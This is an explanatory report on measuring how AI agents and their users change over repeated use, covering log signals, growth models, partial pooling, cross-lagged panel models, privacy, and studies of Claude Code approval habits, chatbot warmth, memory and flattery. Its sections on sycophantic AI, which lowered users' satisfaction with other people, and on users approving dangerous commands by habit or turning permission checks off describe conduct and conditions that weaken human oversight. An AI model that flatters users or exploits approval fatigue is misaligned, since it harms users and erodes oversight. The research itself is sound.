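It isn't always obvious what counts as the same pair. One person may have two accounts or share one with colleagues, and the operator may replace the agent's model several times a year. The pair still counts as the same after a model is replaced, but the operator should record the date of each replacement because it may cause later changes.

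Some companies can't link the episodes at all. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own product, but can't reliably group requests from customers' agents into sessions. Linked data can also include too few sessions per person. Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 each, which is enough to compare groups but not to see how any one person changed.

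### What the logs can show

Logs contain several signs of how much a user relies on an agent. Each has an obvious interpretation and some less obvious ones:

| Change in the log | Obvious interpretation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| More automatic approvals | The user trusts the agent more | The user has discovered the setting, or is tired of clicking |
| More interruptions | The agent makes more mistakes | The user watches more closely, or has stopped approving each step in advance |
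| Fewer corrections | The agent works better | The user checks less, or repairs mistakes by hand |
| Shorter instructions | The agent has learned the user's preferences | The tasks are simpler, or the user cares less about the result |
| Longer stretches without input | The user leaves the agent alone | The tasks are longer, the agent is slower, or the user is watching in silence |
| More personal disclosure | The user feels closer to the agent | The agent asks more personal questions, or something has happened in the user's life |

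Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The company interprets this as growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. Manual approval isn't good evidence of attention either, because people who are asked to approve many actions can stop checking them closely, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

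Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Someone who approves each step in advance has little reason to interrupt, so a user who switches to automatic approval will probably interrupt more even if the agent is as good as before. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, only 32% supplied a correction or missing technical context. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

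A user may supervise an agent throughout a 40-minute turn without giving any input. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Turns also get shorter when a model gets faster, and longer when users attempt more ambitious work.

How much a user discloses is hard to interpret because the agent influences it. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk to a voice agent in ten daily sessions. From the second session on, the agent opened with something personal from the previous conversation, so a count of personal remarks would partly measure the effect of the agent's questions. After each session, the researchers also asked the students how comfortable they felt discussing personal matters, which a conversation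 log doesn't record.

Logs also don't record what happens after the session. Anthropic (2026) added a survey to its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, because usage data didn't show how people thought AI was changing their work. Surveys have their own bias. According to Rao and colleagues, a participant in the NIST workshops warned that users tend to ignore pop-up questions unless they are unhappy.

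### Better work or less checking

A user corrects a piece of work only if it is faulty and the user notices. If f is the share of work that is faulty and c is the share of faults the user notices, then

share of work corrected = f × c

The log contains only the product. If corrections by one user of the coding agent fall from 2% of episodes to 1%, the agent may have improved or the user may have become less attentive:

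| | Faulty work (f) | Faults noticed (c) | Work corrected | Faults left in accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| The agent improves | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| The user checks less | 4% | 25% | 1% | 3% |

The two cases differ in the last column, so the operator can distinguish them by having someone check a random sample of the work the user accepted. Telling 3% from 1% with reasonable confidence takes about 300 episodes, which is two months of one user's work.

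In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check across many users. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users kept 65% of the lines the agent produced when it wrote at least 99% of the final code, and 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny. They also ran a security scanner on the code before and after each change. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for joint changes.

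That is more consistent with less scrutiny than with better output, but it isn't conclusive. Users objected to the agent's work equally often in both kinds of session, after about 46% of prompts, and the two kinds of project may differ in how easily they produce security faults.

A lack of complaints from users is weak evidence that an agent is working well. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The 79% is partly automatic, because 63% of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user had no later turn in which to complain. In longer conversations, which are more relevant to an agent and user who work together repeatedly, users gave no sign in 50% of failures, so a count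 of complaints would still miss half of them.

### When the average changes and no user does

Half of an agent's users approve 10% of its actions automatically and the other half approve 40%, so the average is 25%. Over six months, everyone in the first half leaves. The average rises to 40%, which looks like growing trust, although no user's behavior has changed. A change in case mix works the same way, with kinds of task in place of kinds of user.

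*From Watching to Steering* (2026) found in interviews that some users of coding agents mainly cared about the final outcome, while others often inspected the individual steps to keep a sense of control. If one kind of user tends to stay longer, a graph of reliance against experience will slope even if no one's habits change. The rise from 20% to 40% in Anthropic's data could partly be such an effect, since only the heaviest users reach 750 sessions.

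The same difficulty affects comparisons of long-standing and newer users. Anthropic (2026), in its Economic Index report on learning curves, used one week of conversations to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. Claude rated the long-standing users' conversations as successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and 4 points after further adjustments for the model, the country and the kind of use. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but acknowledges that early adopters may always have been more skilled, and that the data don't include people who signed up a year ago and then left. One week of data can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show how anyone changed over time.

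Following the same people over time removes the problem in the invented example, where those who stayed approved 40% at both the start and the end. However, the result then applies only to people who stay. If the agent got worse for some users and they left, the remaining users' records will still look fine. The operator should report how many users left and what happened in their last weeks.

It also helps to calculate how much the missing cases could change the result. In *SWE-chat*, recorded sessions scored an average of 73 out of 100 for success. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned and never recorded, and each deserved a zero, the true average would be 66. If 30% were missing, it would be 51.

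The relation between two scores within each user can also differ from the relation between users, and can even have the opposite sign. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, repeats a medical example: hard exercise sets off heart attacks in some people, although people who exercise regularly have fewer of them. Similarly, users who write long instructions for a coding agent may undo more of the agent's work than other users do, because their projects are harder, yet each of them may undo less on days when they write more. Advice to users should depend on the relation within each user, which can be measured only with repeated data from the same people.

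### A starting level and a slope for each user

A growth model describes each user's record by a straight line and estimates all the lines together:

y_it = (a + a_i) + (b + b_i)·t + e_it

- y_it is the score of user i in month t, for example the percentage of actions approved automatically.
- a is the average starting level, at t = 0.
- a_i is how far user i starts above or below that average.
- b is the average change per month.
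- b_i is how much faster or slower user i changes than the average.
- e_it is what the line doesn't explain in that month.

With a = 20 and b = 2, the average user's approval rate starts at 20% and rises two points a month. The rate for a user with a_i = −5 and b_i = 3 starts at 15% and rises five points a month, so the model predicts 35% in month 4. If the user approves 38% that month, e_it is 3.

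The model also estimates how much the slopes vary between users, which can't be seen from the average. If b is zero but the b_i have a standard deviation of three points, the average stays flat while about a third of users rise or fall by more than three points every month.

Sumida and colleagues used a simpler version, with a separate level for each participant but one slope for everybody. Their slope for comfort with disclosure was 0.08 points per session on a seven-point scale. That figure describes the average participant, so it can't show whether some of the 24 became much more comfortable while others became less so.

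Growth models can use incomplete records, so a user who leaves after two months still contributes to the estimate of the starting level. The estimates are right if leaving depends only on what the record shows, but wrong if users leave because of something the operator never recorded, such as a bad final episode they didn't bother to undo.

A straight line also describes some changes poorly. Rates near 0% or 100% can't keep moving in a straight line, so analysts usually model the logarithm of the odds instead. If a new model version makes an agent suddenly worse in April, a line fitted from January to June will show a gradual decline. Adding a separate term for each release date lets the statistical model represent a sudden change.

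### How little one user's record reveals

Even if all 200 users of the coding agent have the same underlying rate, undoing on average 3 of 150 episodes a month, about ten of them will undo nothing in a given month by chance. An operator who looked at those ten might conclude that the agent suits them unusually well, or that they have stopped checking its work, but both conclusions would be unfounded.

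Even six months of data is not enough to establish that the agent's failure rate with one user has doubled from 2% to 4%. Chance alone gives a user's monthly undo rate a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, so a slope fitted to six months has a standard error of about 0.27 points a month. If the rate climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over those months, the true slope is 0.4 points a month, only one and a half standard errors from zero. If all 200 users change at the same speed, the standard error of their average slope is only about 0.02 points a month.

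More frequent signals are easier to follow. If each episode has five turns, the user has 750 turns a month. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would take the monthly count from about 38 to 68, an excess of five standard deviations, so it would show within a month. But interruptions are much more ambiguous than undone work. Switching on automatic approval is one decision by the user that may cover thousands of actions, so those actions don't count as independent signs of trust.

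### Partial pooling

Partial pooling improves noisy estimates for individual users by drawing each one towards the group's average:

pooled estimate = w × (user's own rate) + (1 − w) × (group's rate)

w = s² / (s² + v)

Here s is the standard deviation of the users' true rates, and v is the variance that chance adds to one user's measured rate. With more data from a user, v shrinks, w approaches 1 and the estimate depends almost entirely on that user's own record.

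The operator can't observe s directly but can work it out. If the 200 measured rates have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, their variance is about 2.3. Chance accounts for 1.3 of this, so true differences account for the remaining 1.0, and s is one point. For a user with 150 episodes, w is then 0.43. If the users are more alike, with s at half a point, w falls to 0.16:

| Undone episodes in the month | User's own rate | Pooled estimate, s = 1 | Pooled estimate, s = 0.5 |
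|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 4% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| 12 | 8% | 4.6% | 3.0% |

For most users, the pooled figure is the better guess. Someone who undid nothing this month will probably undo something next month, so 1.1% is closer to their true rate than zero.

The bottom row shows the drawback of pooling. If one user's rate has really risen from 2% to 8%, perhaps because of a misleading note in the agent's memory, pooling can reduce the estimate to 3%. The more alike the users normally are, the more strongly the method treats the exception as noise. Yet 12 undone episodes are strong evidence of a real change, because a count that high would appear less than once in five years among 200 unchanged users.

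An operator should therefore use pooled estimates to describe the users and unpooled counts to raise alarms. Another option is a model that assumes a few users are far from the rest, which pulls extreme estimates less toward the group average. If a user's record is long enough, the operator can also pool the latest months with that user's own past instead of with the group.

### Whether the user, the memory or the model changed

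Once a pair has definitely changed, the operator can look for the cause by changing one part and keeping the others the same.

Memory is the easiest part to change. The operator can hide the stored notes in a random half of the user's episodes and compare the results. The notes may be useful, so it is better to hide them than delete them. If the undo rate is 4% with memory and 2% without, memory is causing the extra undos. At 150 episodes a month, it would take about 15 months to show this reliably.

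The experiment may also change the user. One participant in Sumida and colleagues' study said they stopped trying to build a relationship with the agent after it forgot their cat's name, and treated the sessions as language practice instead. A comparison of sessions before and after a memory reset would measure that reaction along with the effect of the missing notes.

Giving the same user a fresh agent tests what the user brings to the pair. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people who already used AI companions the same generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their perceptions of the two had begun to converge. Users therefore don't see a fresh agent as new for long, and a complaint that returns in week three may come from expectations they brought with them. The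 study had no group without companions, so it can't show how much such people's views of a new chatbot would shift in three weeks. About a quarter of the participants also dropped out.

Staggered updates isolate the effect of a new model version. The operator gives it to a random half of the users first, then compares the change in the two halves. If the undo rate rises from 2% to 3% among the 100 users with the new version, and from 2% to 2.4% among the 100 still waiting, the estimated effect of the update is

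(3 − 2) − (2.4 − 2) = 0.6 percentage points

The 0.4 points that both halves share must have another cause, such as harder work in that season. With a month of data on each side of the update, 0.6 points is about 2.4 standard errors. This comparison shows the update's average effect on users, but not its effect on one agent-user pair.

For one pair, replaying old requests gives faster results because the operator can repeat them as often as needed. The operator needs saved copies of the agent's memory and access to the old model version. Here are invented results from 100 replays of the same user's requests under each combination:

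| | Memory from March | Memory from June |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 failures | 5 failures |
| New model | 4 failures | 16 failures |

Neither the new model nor the newer memory causes much trouble alone. The new model apparently misreads something that the agent stored after March, so an operator who tested only one change at a time would have ruled out both. If all four numbers were about 4 but the user was undoing more work than before, the operator should look at the user's newer requests or at how the user judges the results.

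Replays work best for requests that the agent can finish without a further reply from the user. In a long exchange, the user's later messages depend on the agent's earlier answers, so the old messages may not fit the new answers. Researchers have used the *SWE-chat* sessions to build simulated users for such cases, but a simulation of a typical developer may not react as this particular developer would.

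### When each side's past predicts the other's present

User and agent also affect each other. Good work may lead the user to delegate more, and more delegation may change the quality of the work. Psychologists study such two-way influence with the cross-lagged panel model. Let x be the share of actions that the user approves automatically in a month, and y the share of the agent's work that survives. The model is

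x_t = α_x + β_x·x_(t−1) + γ_x·y_(t−1) + d_x

y_t = α_y + β_y·y_(t−1) + γ_y·x_(t−1) + d_y

Each α is a constant, each β measures how much of a score carries over from the previous month, and each d is the unexplained remainder. The main terms of interest are the cross-lagged slopes, γ_x and γ_y. A positive γ_x means that after a month of good work, users approve more than their earlier approvals alone would predict. A positive γ_y means that after a month of more automatic approval, the work is better than earlier work alone would predict.

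In 2015 Ellen Hamaker, Rebecca Kuiper and Raoul Grasman objected that these slopes mix stable differences between people with changes within each person. Usami describes the criticism as a turning point in psychology, where the model had been standard for years.

Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, gives an exact formula for the distortion:

B − F = (I − F)·Ω·(Ω + K)⁻¹

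F is the matrix (table) of true slopes within users, and B is the matrix of slopes that the ordinary model would give with unlimited data. Ω contains the variances and covariance of the stable differences between users. K contains the variances and covariance of users' temporary deviations in the earlier month, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose approvals and quality don't affect each other, so both true γ are zero, and each score carries over with β = 0.2. Stable differences and temporary deviations each have a variance of 1. Users with easy projects always approve more and keep more of the work, so the stable differences have a correlation of 0.5, while the temporary deviations are uncorrelated. According to Cao's formula, the ordinary model estimates both γ at 0.11 and both β at 0.57. An analyst would report that good work builds trust and trust improves the work, when neither is true.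 If the true γ were −0.05 in both directions, the ordinary model would estimate +0.08.

Hamaker and colleagues address this problem with the random-intercept version. It splits each score into the group's average for that month, a stable part for each user and a temporary deviation, then applies the two equations only to the deviations. The slopes then describe what follows when a user approves more than they usually do.

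This version needs at least three measurements of each user. Cao proves that three are enough if the slopes stay the same over time, unless some deviation never fades. The exception is needed because a permanent deviation looks exactly like a stable trait. If a user permanently lost trust in the agent just before the first measurement, the model couldn't distinguish that user from one who had always been distrustful.

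Usami criticizes the remedy for assuming that the stable part is unrelated to the temporary deviations. This assumption probably fails for new users of an agent. If everyone starts with manual approval, a user who will eventually approve 80% automatically starts 80 points below that level, and one who will settle at 20% starts only 20 points below. The starting deviation then depends on the stable part. Leaving out the first weeks, before users have settled into their habits, would probably reduce the problem.

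Neither version establishes causes. A deadline might make a user approve more this month and also write careless requests that lower the quality of next month's work. The slopes would then make it look as if approving more had lowered quality. The time step also matters, because if a user reacts to a bad episode within an hour, the cause and the effect will fall in the same monthly figure.

Small samples limit these models further. Sumida and colleagues judged 24 participants too few for the random-intercept version, so they gave each participant a separate fixed level. They tested 20 directed links between five ratings and found five significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. With only ten sessions per person, fixed levels also tend to make scores seem to carry over from one session to the next less than they do. An operator with 200 users and a year of monthly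 scores would have much better data on its users as a group, but not on any one pair of agent and user.

### A record of a pair is a record of a person

The data needed to track an agent and its user over time also show when the user works, how often they make mistakes, whether they read what they approve and, if the agent is a companion, what they confide in it. A company that looks for inattentive users to protect them therefore also creates records that those users' employers might want to see.

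Removing names doesn't solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activity can identify its user even when the identifier reveals nothing. Before releasing *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues used automatic tools to remove names, addresses and passwords, and they included only public code repositories whose developers had chosen to share their logs. Requiring consent is fairer to users, but Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that it makes the sample less typical because the people who agree are mostly early adopters.

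Aggregation means storing or publishing figures only for groups. Anthropic studies Claude's use this way and leaves out any group with too few customers or tool calls. This protects people who use Claude in unusual ways, but it also removes those uses from the results. Anthropic's staff can't read the underlying conversations, so they can't check most of Claude's classifications by hand.

The loss is more serious for pairs of agents and users. If the operator of the coding agent publishes nothing about groups smaller than ten, a fault that affects eight users won't appear in the published data. If monthly averages don't link one month's users to the next, they can't distinguish change within users from the departure of some of them. Giving every user a new random identifier each month causes the same problem, because tracking a change in a user requires an identifier that lasts as long as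 the change.

Group totals can still expose individuals. If 200 users undid 600 episodes in a month, and 199 of them undid 594, the remaining user undid six. The operator can prevent this by adding random noise to published totals. Noise with a standard deviation of ten episodes barely affects a total of 600 but conceals whether one person undid three or six. The same noise prevents anyone from using the totals to find the one agent-user pair that has changed.

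A reasonable compromise is to do the linking inside the operator's system and release only summaries. The software computes each user's level and slope, deletes the text of the episodes after a set time, and reports the distribution of slopes across all users. When one pair's scores trigger an alarm, the user could be the first to see the record, since they know whether the work has become harder and can decide whether to let anyone else look.

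## What studies of repeated use have found

Researchers have studied repeated use of AI systems in two main ways. AI companies analyse logs of users who delegate work to agents, mostly coding agents. Other researchers, at universities and AI companies, recruit people to talk with a chatbot about personal matters and survey them over days or weeks. The logs are far larger than the survey datasets, but they contain little about what users think or feel.

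### Delegating work to Claude Code

In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, experienced users approved more actions automatically and interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic thinks these users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. But users who stop approving each action in advance would probably interrupt more often however closely they watch.

A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the switch alone doesn't explain the extra interruptions. Suppose experience only raises the use of automatic approval, from 20% to 40% of sessions, and the interruption rate under each setting stays the same. If sessions have equally many turns under both settings, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns under automatic approval and 1% under manual approval for the overall rate to rise from 5% to 9% of turns. Such a wide gap seems unlikely, so experienced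 users probably interrupt more even under the same setting. They may be paying closer attention or, as Anthropic acknowledges, bringing harder tasks that need more human input.

The comparison still doesn't prove that experience changes users' behavior, because users who reach 750 sessions are unusual. The approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so a user had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who use an agent that much may have preferred automatic approval from their first week.

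The longest stretches of work without human input also grew. Between late September and early January, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed around 45 seconds. Anthropic notes that the rise didn't jump when new models came out, so better models were probably not the only cause. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled within about a month. Anthropic suspects that the new users, and a return from holiday hobby projects to narrower work tasks, brought it down. If so, changes in users and their projects may also have contributed to the earlier rise.

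The agent affects turn length too, because a turn ends when Claude Code stops to ask something. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. A new version that asked fewer questions would have longer turns, even if users trusted it no more.

Data from Anthropic's own staff provide better evidence that people can intervene less and still get good results. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. However, Claude judged whether the tasks succeeded, and the staff may have had better models by December.

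### Approval by habit

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, compared with 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show that, because if only one request in 100 should be refused, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99%.

Two other results make habit a more likely explanation. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the clearly dangerous commands, all of which an attentive person should have refused.

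The fall in the testers' refusal rate over a session is weaker evidence that approving many requests makes people careless. Anthropic says that the dangerous command appeared partway through each session, but doesn't say that the timing was random. Even if it was, testers who click quickly get through more requests in the same time, so those who had already seen 50 may have been less careful from the start. The experiment also covers only single sessions, so it can't show whether attention declines over months.

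Many users have reduced the number of requests they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. For nearly all of them, the rule was broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still appear and excludes people who have stopped reviewing actions entirely.

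On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. Since then, the share of sessions without manual approval can rise without any user trusting the agent more. Anyone who uses that share to measure trust should analyse the periods before and after the change separately.

### Expertise and experience

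Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines users' skill at a task rather than how long they have used the agent. Claude read about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and rated each user's expertise at the task on five levels. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner.

People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

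Most of that gap probably comes from differences in the work and the circumstances. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found 9% more actions and 13% more output for each additional level of expertise. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, compared with 140% and over 400% before adjustment.

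Experts also succeeded more often. Novices reached "verified success", which requires evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher reached it in 28% to 33%. The expertise and success ratings aren't independent, though. Asking Claude to check the right things raises a user's expertise rating, and if those checks are tests that pass, they also count as evidence of success. The relative difference is smaller on a looser measure that doesn't require such evidence. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the other users in 91% to 92%.

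The study has too few sessions per person to show whether people become more expert by using Claude Code, but it does show how quickly the mix of tasks can change. Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%.

### How a chatbot's manner affects people

Studies of personal conversations can use random assignment, in which chance decides which chatbot each person gets. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference that is too large to be luck must come from the chatbot. Four of the six studies below did this:

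| Subject | People | Length | What chance decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice and topic | 981 | 4 weeks, daily | Text or one of two voices; kind of topic |
| Warmth | 2,028 | 4 weeks, every weekday | How warm the AI was; kind of topic; whether it had memory |
| Flattery | 1,364 | 3 weeks, 12 conversations | Flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or no AI |
| Personalisation | 992 | 5 days, daily | Memory, a personal profile, or neither |
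| A new companion | 110 | 4 weeks, weekly | Nothing |
| Memory and disclosure | 24 | 10 daily sessions | Nothing |

For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to a version with a neutral voice, and some talked to one with a more expressive voice. By the end, the voice groups were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. The expressive-voice group scored an estimated 0.03 points lower than the text group on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and 0.11 points lower on a dependence scale from 1 to 5.

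Those estimates compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, but usage time was not randomly assigned. People using the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 minutes for those using text, and people who used the chatbot longer tended to be more dependent on it. If the voice led people to stay longer, its overall effect could be smaller than the estimate or even be in the opposite direction.

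The heaviest users ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. This correlation doesn't establish that heavy use caused the changes, since someone having a lonely month might talk to a chatbot more. The average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk for hours. Loneliness fell very slightly across the whole sample, but the study had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out other causes such as holidays or the season.

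The closest later trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how warmly the AI behaved. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user.

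In the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants tired of the warm versions about as quickly as they came to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions clearly more helpful.

Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Participants with a warm AI reported more sadness when conversations ended, by an average of 6 points out of 100. At the end of the study, they were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness rose over the month in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions. But most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so the approaching end of the study may explain much of it.

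Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell, and 23% liked the AI less while becoming sadder to part from it. This figure can't be taken as the share of users who become dependent, because individual ratings are noisy, and sorting people by the direction of two noisy trends would put some of them in every group even if nobody had changed. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative, because noise affects them all. About four more people in every 100 fell into this group with a warm AI than with a cold one.

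Using a warm AI for a month had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The estimated effect was zero, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out all but a very small average effect, though a few vulnerable people could still have been harmed.

Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. A month later, those people had half the odds of choosing to say goodbye to the AI compared with people in the first study. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker than those between warm and cold versions of the AI.

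The most useful result for an operator may be that moderately warm versions were the most popular and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the version that had the largest effects. A slightly warmer update could therefore increase users' attachment, even if the model's work stayed the same.

### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

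In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had participants talk to an AI about something unwise they had done or were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. One group used a sycophantic AI that supported whatever the user thought, and another used a neutral AI that set out several points of view. Both ran on GPT-4o, and neither had access to earlier conversations.

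Participants with the flattering AI were less satisfied with their contact with other people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If you picked one person from each group at random, the one with the flattering AI would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

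The researchers had registered satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so it deserves more caution than their main outcomes. One main outcome was whether people would rather ask the AI or someone close to them for advice. People still preferred those close to them, but by 0.37 points less with the flattering AI. This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so there is little sign that it grew with use. People did feel more understood by the AI over time, and this feeling grew faster with the flattering version.

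The study assigned people to an AI at random, so flattery very probably caused these differences. The main results on satisfaction and advice compare the flattering AI with a neutral one, so they don't show what using chatbots does in general. The study also included a group with no AI, which is a better basis for that question.

Ratings collected after each conversation would have misled an operator, because participants consistently found the flattering AI more helpful and more understanding. In a separate test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose it over a neutral AI and a challenging one. To notice the effect on human contact, a company would have to ask users about their lives outside the product. It would need about 400 people in each group to detect a difference of this size reliably, and no one could detect it from a single user's record.

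### Getting used to an AI

People's views of an AI also change over time, regardless of its manner. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), participants asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's AI had summaries of earlier conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither. Repeated contact did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice, and the two kinds had different effects.

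All three groups talked to the AI every day, so the finding about repeated contact doesn't come from a randomised comparison. Participants also discussed a different topic and took another survey each day, and either could have changed their ratings. The study may also have missed small effects of personalisation. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330. With groups of that size, a simple comparison at the end of the study would miss an effect as small as that of flattery about a quarter of the time.

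In the study of companion users, Hwang and colleagues compared participants' ratings of the new chatbot over a month with the ratings they had given their own companions beforehand. Many of the ratings were close in the first week. The gap widened on 16 of 22 measures in the second week, then narrowed in the third and fourth. For perceived intelligence, the gap was 0.01 points in the first week, 0.81 in the second and 0.24 in the fourth.

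At least some people's views must have changed, because the loss of participants who disliked the new chatbot could not plausibly explain the whole change in perceived intelligence. Only 11 participants dropped out between the second and fourth weeks, and 84 remained. To account for the whole change, those 11 would have needed an average gap of about five points in the second week, which is hardly possible on a seven-point scale.

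The convergence was only partial. Hwang and colleagues also asked how intense the relationship was, and on that measure the new chatbot was 0.92 points behind in the first week and still 0.81 behind in the fourth. People came to see it as about as capable as their own companion, but they did not feel nearly as close to it. A study that stopped after two weeks would have found the two diverging, so the conclusion can depend heavily on when the measurements end.

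### Whether memory brings people closer

In Sumida and colleagues' study of students and a voice agent with memory, only one of five ratings, comfort with personal disclosure, rose reliably. The other four (familiarity, enjoyment, conversation quality and how well the agent seemed to remember) showed no clear trend.

When students felt that the agent remembered more than usual, they tended to be more comfortable disclosing things in the next session. Sumida and colleagues suggest that an agent's memory encourages people to open up. But students who had enjoyed one session also thought the agent's memory was better in the next, so feeling remembered seems to depend partly on how the relationship is going. All the students had the same agent with the same memory system, so the study can't show what would happen without a memory system.

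Kirk and colleagues could isolate the effect of memory because they randomly assigned whether a participant's AI had access to earlier conversations. Participants easily noticed the difference, rating the AI's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. But memory didn't affect how much they liked the AI or their wellbeing after a month. It increased how much they saw the AI as a friend by only 3 points out of 100, while warmth changed that rating by 14 points. Warm versions also seemed more personalised, even when they remembered nothing. Like the students' ratings, this suggests that people don't judge an AI's memory by its recall alone.

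The student study also tested something close to monitoring a single agent-user pair. Sumida and colleagues tried to predict sudden falls in a student's ratings from hundreds of measurements of text, voice and video in earlier sessions, including departures from that student's own baseline. These measurements gave only a weak warning, even though they contain far more information than most operators record. On the study's accuracy measure, random guessing scores about the same as the share of sessions with a fall. The forecast scored 0.24 for familiarity, where guessing would score 0.17, and 0.12 for enjoyment, where guessing would score 0.10. The best result was for comfort with disclosure, 0.20 against 0.09, but it rests on only 18 falls.

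### What the logs and the surveys can't show

The experiments involve much less contact than ordinary work with an agent. Participants in Fang and colleagues' study spent about two and a half hours with ChatGPT over four weeks, and those in Kirk and colleagues' study spent at most three and a half hours with their AI. Anthropic puts the average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week. An effect that takes months of heavy use to appear would not show up in these experiments. Effects that appear in the first few conversations may also fade later, as the appeal of warmth did.

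The people and situations also differ. Experimenters paid participants to talk on a schedule, usually about assigned topics and mostly with models already dated by 2026. Claude Code's users chose to use it and had work to finish. One can't conclude from the flattery study that a coding agent that praises its users will make them less satisfied with colleagues, or from the logs that people grow to trust a companion as they might a coding agent.

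The logs, by contrast, record exactly what hundreds of thousands of people did, but not whether someone who approved an action had read it. People also weren't randomly assigned to become experienced, switch off permission checks or have expert knowledge. The study with paid testers comes closest to an experiment on approval, since every tester faced a command that Anthropic knew was dangerous, but it didn't assign people to different amounts of experience.

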